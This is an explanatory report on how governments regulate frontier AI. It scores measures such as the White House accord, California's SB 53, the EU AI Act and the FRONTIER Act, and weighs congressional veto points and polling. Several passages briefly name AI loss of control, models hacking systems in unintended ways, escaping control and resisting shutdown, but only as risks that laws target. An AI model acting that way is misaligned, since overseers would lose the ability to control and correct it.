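# What makes governments act on advanced AI risk, and how technology executives influence them

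## What counts as strong government action, and where governments stand

Since 2023 governments have been deciding what to require of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their measures range from signed promises with no legal force to powers to take a model off the market. A forecaster, official or campaigner judging one of these governments has to ask whether it will impose binding rules on the developers, how strict the rules will be, and how soon they will apply.

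US federal policy on advanced AI has changed repeatedly since 2023. In October of that year, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the federal government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Seventeen months later, he signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new models before release (PPC Land, 2026). Ten days after that, a letter from his Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. The department allowed them back before the end of the month.

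### Frontier models and advanced AI risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write, program and carry out long tasks across many fields. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and most have based theirs on the amount of computation used in training. California's statute sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth of that. Developers can count operations before a model exists, which makes the threshold easy to apply, but computation is only a proxy for what a model can do.

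Trump's order of 2 June 2026 uses a different test, a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The passage quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) gives the Treasury, War and Commerce secretaries 60 days to build the benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". This test measures the danger more directly, but because it is classified, outsiders can't check which models fall under the order. A second federal definition may follow. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an order of 29 September told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days.

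Advanced AI risk is the danger that advanced AI systems will cause large-scale harm. This could happen through misuse, when someone uses a model to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon, or through loss of human control, when a system acts in ways its operators did not authorise and cannot stop. Much AI policy does not address this risk. The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 called for protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use the technology, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Congress could enact all of these proposals as a major AI law without addressing advanced AI risk.

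### The scale

| Step | What the government has done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to frontier developers | Federal statute in the United States |
| 1 | Obtained voluntary pledges | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| 2 | Imposed a duty to disclose safety plans or test results | Biden's order of 2023 |
| 3 | Required outside audits or incident reports | California's SB 53 |
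| 4 | Taken the power to order changes or stop a release | The EU's AI Act |
| 5 | Imposed licensing, caps on training, or a halt | Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence |

Strong action begins at step 3. Below that, a company reports on its own safety, and officials or the public read the report. From step 3 up, someone else checks the report, or the company must tell the state about its failures. Step 3 is broad enough to include both a law that requires only incident reports and a stronger one that also requires outside audits.

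The proposals now before Congress cover most of the scale. The Associated Press lists transparency rules for high-risk models (step 2), mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models (both step 3), and Sanders's permanent ban (step 5). Some lawmakers also want certain companies to preserve a "kill switch" that would let them stop their own systems after a breach. Requiring companies to keep the switch is a design rule, and it reaches step 4 only if an official may order a company to use it. In early December 2026, the AP found no clear consensus on which of these ideas could make it into a final bill.

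A pledge, a law in force and a law that officials have enforced need separate scores, because each can exist without the next. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, her state's frontier AI law, in December 2025, but developers owe no incident reports under it until 1 January 2027. In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models began a full year before the European Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them. Measures also differ in who can undo them. Biden's step 2 duty rested on an executive order, so one signature ended it, whereas only another vote or a court can undo a statute. A forecast that a government "will regulate frontier AI by 2027" can therefore be true on one reading and false on another, and it is of little use unless it specifies the step, the legal form and the date.

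### Where governments stood in December 2026

| Government and measure | Step | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: White House accord | 1 | Signed 29 September 2026 | No penalties; first agreed dates are 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| United States: order of 2 June 2026 on pre-release review | 1 | 2 June 2026 | Companies take part by choice |
| United States: export-control letter to Anthropic | A single act at step 4 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Used, then lifted |
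| United States: order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws | Off the scale | 11 December 2025 | Pressure on states, not on developers |
| California: SB 53 | 3 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General may seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | 3, from 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| European Union: AI Act, general-purpose models | 4 | Duties 2 August 2025; Commission's powers 2 August 2026 | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; power to restrict or recall a model |
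| United Kingdom: pledges and voluntary testing | 1 | No frontier AI statute | None in law |
| China: interim measures on generative AI | 4, mainly over content | 15 August 2023 | Security assessment and filing before public launch |

These sums are the maximum a regulator may seek. The two American state laws earn their score because they require incident reports. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure on frontier developers, and its score likewise depends on whether the final text requires an audit or an incident report, and from what date.

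The Chinese row is the most likely to mislead. Before offering the Chinese public a chatbot capable of shaping opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This is close to a licence and far more than any American developer faces at home, although the assessment deals largely with what the system will say, especially about politics. The rule shows that the Chinese state can hold back a release, but it is much weaker evidence that the state would do so because of a model's hacking skill or tendency to escape control.

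Britain's row is based on pledges, and the newest did not begin as a government measure. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, ten commitments whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The talks followed an invitation from King Charles III to a meeting in Scotland, and a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the text.

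The American order of December 2025 has no step because it puts no duty on developers. Trump aimed it at the states, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the reason as "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws". Under the order, as Digital Policy Alert summarises it, a state's AI laws can affect its eligibility for federal broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission is to open a proceeding on a national reporting and disclosure standard. The Justice Department added an AI task force in January 2026. Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that a larger body, announced on 5 November, has taken over its work, and that the new body's brief includes advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without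 burdensome regulation". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 keeps its 3. But scoring only what a government does to developers leaves out the federal government's efforts to lower the states' scores.

### Scoring one case: the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is 308 words long by the Associated Press's count. Five of the signatories were chief executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Others came to the White House that day but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to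 Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* prints most of the text. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
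2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards. The most important sentence for a forecast comes near the end: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ..."

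The accord's third layer is outside audits, which is a step 3 subject, but the accord has only step 1 force. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists what the text lacks: penalties, a federal agency to supervise compliance, a certification process, qualifications for auditors, a standard of independence, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. A company can choose its auditor, pay it and keep the report private. The most common scoring mistake in this field is to credit a document for mentioning audits, oversight or controls without checking whether it requires them.

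The accord had no deadlines either when it was signed, but it has some now. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. These dates do not move the accord up the scale, because a company that misses one breaks no law. But by February 2027 an outsider should be able to see which of the six have named an auditor, and a forecaster can treat that as evidence of how reliable a pledge to this administration is.

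The accord is arguably stronger than a score of 1 implies. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the promises are public, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that breaks them. This is plausible, but the essay also raises the questions of who would decide whether a control is "robust", what sanctions would apply, and what happens when a new developer never signs. The Associated Press reported in October that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but it said the investigation concerned dangers to consumers, not broken promises under the accord. A score of 1 is right until the FTC brings a case over the pledge itself.

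Pledges sometimes come before firmer action. Under Biden, fifteen companies signed an earlier round of pledges in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House (2024), which described Biden's executive order as building on those commitments. The United States therefore went from step 1 to step 2 within months, but it lost that gain in January 2025. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who now co-directs the nonprofit AI Now, told the Associated Press that the earlier pledges included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks. If she is right, the new accord is weaker than the earlier pledges.

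### A release stopped without a frontier AI law

The June letter to Anthropic is harder to classify. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department uses under export law to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence. Whether an AI company "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt is an open legal question. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to (S&P Global, 2026).

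The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Meanwhile, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

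So the US government stopped a frontier release in 2026, which is what step 4 describes, while federal law on frontier developers stood at 0. Both can be true because the letter used old export powers and bound one company for eighteen days. Forecast International adds that the letter fitted badly with the order of 2 June, because the benchmark meant to define a dangerous model was almost certainly unfinished. Single acts like this should be recorded separately. They show that a government is able and willing to intervene, but they are weak evidence of whether it will accept a standing rule that binds itself as well as the companies.

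### The case for strong action and the case against

Supporters argue that the companies cannot be the only judges of systems they describe as potentially catastrophic. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a leading post on OpenAI's safety team, told the AP that model generations are weeks apart and that the accord is "no substitute for hard law."

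Opponents reply that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive for a technology that changes this fast. The Cato Institute prefers that developers choose their own auditors, without government licensing. Trump objects on strategic grounds, describing a race with China that has a winner, a loser and no "second place" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

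Much of the dispute is about whether a legislature can write a duty that will still make sense for the next generation of models. A duty to undergo audits will probably stay useful longer than a technical specification, which is one reason so many proposals cluster at step 3. Both sides can cite the June letter. Opponents see it as an example of discretionary power over releases, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected in a post quoted by CNA to "the government picking the customers". Supporters can answer that officials intervened even without a statute, and that nothing specified when they could do so or on what evidence.

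### What to check, in order

Six checks help in judging whether a government will reach step 3 or higher. They start with the one that can settle the question on its own.

1. Whose agreement the measure needs. Any veto point, meaning a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop it, can outweigh broad support everywhere else.
2. What the public wants, and how much the issue weighs when people vote. Legislators can safely ignore an opinion that costs them no seats.
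3. What technology executives and their money can do. Executives talk to heads of government directly, and they can help or hurt the legislators who write the rules.
4. Rivalry between states. A leader who believes the country is in a race will count a limit on domestic companies as a gain for the other side.
5. Incidents. A visible harm can put a stalled bill back on the agenda, though it can just as easily produce hearings and another pledge.
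6. The state's own expertise, staff and legal powers. Officials who cannot test a model have to take the developer's word for it, even with a step 4 law behind them.

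## Whose agreement a law needs, and who is for and against one

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis examines why some governments change policy easily and others hardly at all. His "veto players" are the holders of veto points, and a proposal succeeds only if each of them prefers it to the existing rules. Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and change gets harder as the players' preferences move apart. If no single proposal suits them all, the existing rules stay, even if every player dislikes them.

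Counting the institutions that must agree is therefore not enough to judge how hard a law is to pass. Two bodies that want the same thing amount to one obstacle, so a House and a Senate under the same party can behave almost like a single player. What happens if no law passes also matters. If Congress does nothing about frontier AI, developers face no federal statute but are still subject to California's law and, from January 2027, New York's. A company that can comply with those laws cheaply loses little from deadlock, while one that expects many more state laws has a reason to bargain.

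### The path through Congress

A bill goes first to one or more committees, whose chairs decide whether it gets a hearing and a vote. AI involves so many subjects that this stage can take up most of a two-year Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page AI package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split the package into 11. The Science Committee approved those in its field in July, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act, the part on frontier models, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and also to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its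 sponsors have to start again.

Committees also compete over jurisdiction. The incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills but cannot approve or block them. A single AI committee would remove several of the points where a bill can be blocked, but its chair could then block any AI bill alone.

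A bill needs only a simple majority on the House floor. In the Senate, opponents can keep most bills from a final vote by filibuster, a delaying tactic that only 60 senators can end. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill also becomes law if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will have 260 House seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026), with two Louisiana seats going to runoffs on 12 December. Republicans will have 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. The Senate will divide 56 to 44, as KSL reported in *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

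| Stage | Votes needed if all members vote | Democrats from January 2027 | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, to pass a bill | 218 of 435 | 260 | 0 |
| Senate, to end a filibuster | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| House, to override a veto | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate, to override a veto | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

Tallies from before the Minnesota recount, with 259 Democrats, put the number of House Republicans needed to override a veto at 31. A Democratic win in either Louisiana runoff would lower that number again. Absences would lower it too, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the members voting. The table also assumes that every Democrat votes yes. Jeffries could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill, but Schumer would need another Republican for each Democratic senator who defects.

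Floor time is limited too. The Korea Times, in *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), describes a 100-day Democratic agenda built on living costs and oversight of the Trump administration. AI legislation will have to compete with both, although exit polls suggest that AI influenced many votes.

Trump's position is the hardest to judge. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). In June, Axios reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies (*What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). None of these statements is a threat to veto a particular AI bill, and the accord that Trump signed in September leaves open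 the possibility that its steps will one day become law. A White House statement on a specific bill would be much better evidence than his general remarks.

### Must-pass bills

Sponsors can avoid some of these steps by attaching their measure to a must-pass bill, such as the defence budget. A president who dislikes the measure can then block it only by vetoing the whole bill, and a committee chair who would have stalled it may never get the chance. Leaders of both parties in the House supported this route in November 2026 for limits on chip exports. It is probably less suited to a full safety law, because an export limit adds to a system that officials already run, whereas an audit regime needs a new office, money, and consent from the committees whose jurisdiction it affects.

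Opponents of regulation have also used this method. In 2025 they tried twice to override state AI laws by statute, both times through bills that Congress was expected to pass.

### The fight over state laws

Since 2025 Congress has argued at least as much about whether to preempt state AI laws as about what to require of developers. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in that year's budget bill. It would have stripped federal funding from states that enforced such rules, according to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. The proposal was tied to funding because budget bills of this type can pass the Senate by a simple majority only if their contents affect federal money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the clause.

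That vote does not show that senators supported regulating AI. They removed one clause from a bill that the Republican majority then passed and Trump signed, so no Republican had to oppose the president on the bill itself. A second attempt, in the defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year, also failed, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

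Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His order of December 2025, Executive Order 14365, used broadband money to put pressure on states and gave a Justice Department task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging their AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state AI law wherever the two conflict. In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected to federal preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

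The administration also went back to Congress with a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state laws imposing "undue burdens". States would keep some powers, including laws of general application, zoning, and rules for their own use of AI (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The framework also opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Blackburn, who had defeated the moratorium, now sponsored a bill that combined preemption with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Her change of side suggests that some Republican opposition to preemption depended on what conservatives would get in return.

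### The FRONTIER Act, from ceiling to floor

The package that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo an outside audit every six months. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found the transparency and reporting duties similar to those already in the California and New York laws, so the audits were the larger addition.

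The trade groups BSA and ITI supported the draft, but few groups outside industry liked its terms. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). On the right, Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner).

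Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill with narrower preemption. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
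- A large developer (revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development) must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- A very large developer (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent) must also keep a licensed verification organisation on hand to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. That organisation has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

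The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come through weapons assistance, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. The Commerce Secretary may suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that such a risk is imminent. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, and renewing an order requires a new finding. Breaking an order can cost $10 million per violation per day. The bill would put the United States at step 3 of the scale through its reporting and audit duties, and at step 4 through the emergency orders.

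The emergency section would also give companies some protection. It would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Companies that disliked the improvised letter to Anthropic in June have reason to want such a procedure. The section might not stop another export-control letter, though, because the department could claim to be acting on different grounds.

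The July text still barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the ban targeted the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The text let states keep their general laws, rules for people and firms that use AI, and protections for minors.

On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that, unlike the earlier version, would let any state law more protective than the federal one survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the rewrite also adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Politico also reported that Obernolte had not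 agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Letting states keep stricter laws removes one side's main objection by taking away what the other side wants most. A company would gain a federal regulator and still face most of the patchwork of state laws, because it would have to obey every stricter one. Courts would also have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, if a state required incident reports within a day but defined an incident more narrowly than Congress does, a judge would have to rule on whether the state law was stronger or weaker than the federal one.

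### Rival federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm's survey covers many other proposals, some still outlines. The table gives scores for the proposals most relevant to frontier developers.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provision | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
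| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | A right to sue over hacking by AI agents | Off the scale |
| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (Democrat) | Prompt reports of serious incidents, including loss of control | 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders | 3 and 4 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | Companies must be able to shut systems down, and Homeland Security may order it | 4 |
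| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (Democrat) | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | 5 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | 5 |

Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill does not fit on the scale because it relies on lawsuits for enforcement. It may be easier to pass because it needs no new regulator, which avoids one of the White House's stated objections. However, the lawsuits would come only after harm had occurred.

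What the Sanders bill would ban depends largely on its definition of superintelligence. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to switch it off. The ban would apply to future systems if a model had to meet all the criteria, but it might cover models that companies already use if meeting one were enough.

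### What each camp wants

Groups concerned with catastrophic risk want audits, incident reports and a power to intervene, and most of them softened their opposition once the sponsors narrowed the preemption of state laws. Encode AI, Secure AI Now and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) all praise the July bill while asking for changes in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. AVERI asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. A sponsor's press release selects friendly comments, so it is better evidence of which groups changed position than of how many did.

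Advocates of a halt think audits are not enough. Irreplaceable, a new group, began a seven-figure campaign in December modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. The incoming Congress has members who campaigned on similar ideas, including Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. These members might accept the FRONTIER Act as a start, or vote against it because they see it as a substitute for what they want. There are so few of them in the House that Jeffries doesn't need their votes, but in the Senate every Democratic vote matters.

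Unions, child-safety groups and populist Republicans joined the fight over state laws mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The labour federation AFL-CIO criticised the June draft, and unions want to protect jobs and working conditions. Child-safety campaigners rely on state rules for chatbots and social media, which the July text left alone. Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, wants the new Congress to take up social media and data centres along with AI. Blackburn's list of children, creators, conservatives and communities is a fair guide to populist Republicans' concerns. A bill on model audits offers these groups little, even if it no longer threatens them.

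State officials of both parties defend their power to legislate. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had written a frontier safety bill that the White House called "unfixable" in a letter to the state's Senate majority leader. The bill died, and Fiefia then unseated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he would leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states but let Washington handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which leaves room for a deal.

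AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, before it became law, while several trade associations opposed it. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. It is easier to support audits in general than a particular auditor with access to unredacted records, so the test will be how each developer responds to the legislative text. Venture investors, most prominently Andreessen Horowitz, favour one national rule, arguing that start-ups cannot follow fifty state rules. That argument is weaker against a bill that exempts anyone training below 10^26 operations. Employees of AI companies entered the debate with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. The June draft included protections for whistleblowers, and Fiefia's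 Utah bill would have let them sue.

### The opponents' case

The best-known number on the industry side comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, how much slower adoption reduces output, and how much tax the Treasury would have collected on that output. Broadband Breakfast points out that the adoption and productivity figures are CCIA's own and that no independent estimate supports them.

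Even a sound estimate of this kind would be of little use in judging the FRONTIER Act. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, across every use of the technology. Trahan's office named three state laws as targets of the July bill, all aimed at a handful of developers. Preempting those three could recover at most a tiny fraction of the $600 billion. That figure is relevant to the case for a much broader override.

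CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a more practical case for preemption. He told a panel on 1 December that states can write conflicting rules, such as requiring age checks while restricting the personal data needed to perform them. This hurts small firms most, he said, and some may withdraw from difficult states. Butler replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections, which would leave few companies facing conflicting rules. The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest, since Schruers said he wants uniform rules rather than preemption "for its own sake", and Butler would accept uniform rules if they were strict.

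### Blocking a law and passing one

Opponents of preemption have won almost every fight over it in Congress. They stripped out the moratorium, kept its successor out of the defence bill and got Trahan to rewrite her text twice. This required them to share one objection, but not to agree on what should replace state laws. To pass a law, they would have to agree on a single text and then win over the Republican senators and the president, who are outside the coalition.

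Some evidence suggests that blockers can become supporters. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, and backed the July bill after the sponsors confined it to catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, attributes the switch to seven weeks of talks. The group switched while the bill still had Obernolte's name on it. The November rewrite should please more of the June opponents, but it may drive away the bill's leading Republican.

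Congress recently passed an AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which forbids publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It is the only law listed as enacted in Steptoe (2026), a law firm's tracker of selected federal AI bills up to February of that year. The victims were easy to picture, Melania Trump campaigned for the Act, and it required nothing of the companies that train models. The Senate also voted 73 to 25 in November 2026 to advance a bill on energy permits that would have regulators protect households from the power costs of data centres. Both cases show that 60 senators can agree on an AI measure when the harm is familiar and the White House is friendly or has something to gain, but not that they would agree on audits of frontier models.

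To pass, a bill would probably have to give the president something on preemption without losing the Democrats who have just rejected the ceiling. Congress could let federal rules replace state rules only on audits and incident reports, and only once the federal auditors are working. That would meet AVERI's request and come close to Fiefia's division of labour. Congress could also combine the safety duties with items from the March framework. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended that kind of alignment to Democrats in the Associated Press, but warned that they may struggle to satisfy their constituents with the result.

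Endorsements and co-sponsors are the easiest signs of support to count, but most of them come from people who cannot block a bill. A forecaster would learn more if Obernolte signed on to the rewritten bill or a few Republican senators sponsored a version of it. More state laws would also matter, because each one makes the lack of a federal rule worse for industry.

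## Public opinion and how much it weighs

To gauge the public pressure on those who can block a bill, a forecaster needs separate measures of what people say they support, how much the issue affects their vote (its salience), and how they actually voted.

| Measure | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Support | To compare designs for a law, or to judge whether a vote for it would be risky | Approving of something costs the respondent nothing |
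| Salience | To judge whether legislators can afford to ignore the issue | Small changes in the question produce very different answers |
| Votes | To judge what politicians will have learned from an election | A vote for a candidate reflects many issues at once |

### Support for regulation

Roughly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about as many think the government has done too little to regulate it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February, reported in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about regulation directly. Fox News asked voters to choose between caution and speed,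 as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | Who answered | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2% and 16% |
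| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65% too little |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% and 20% |

Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Its "too quickly" figure is still almost the same as AP-NORC's, so most of the unsure seem to be people who would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slow". But the two polls are eight months apart, and opinion may have changed.

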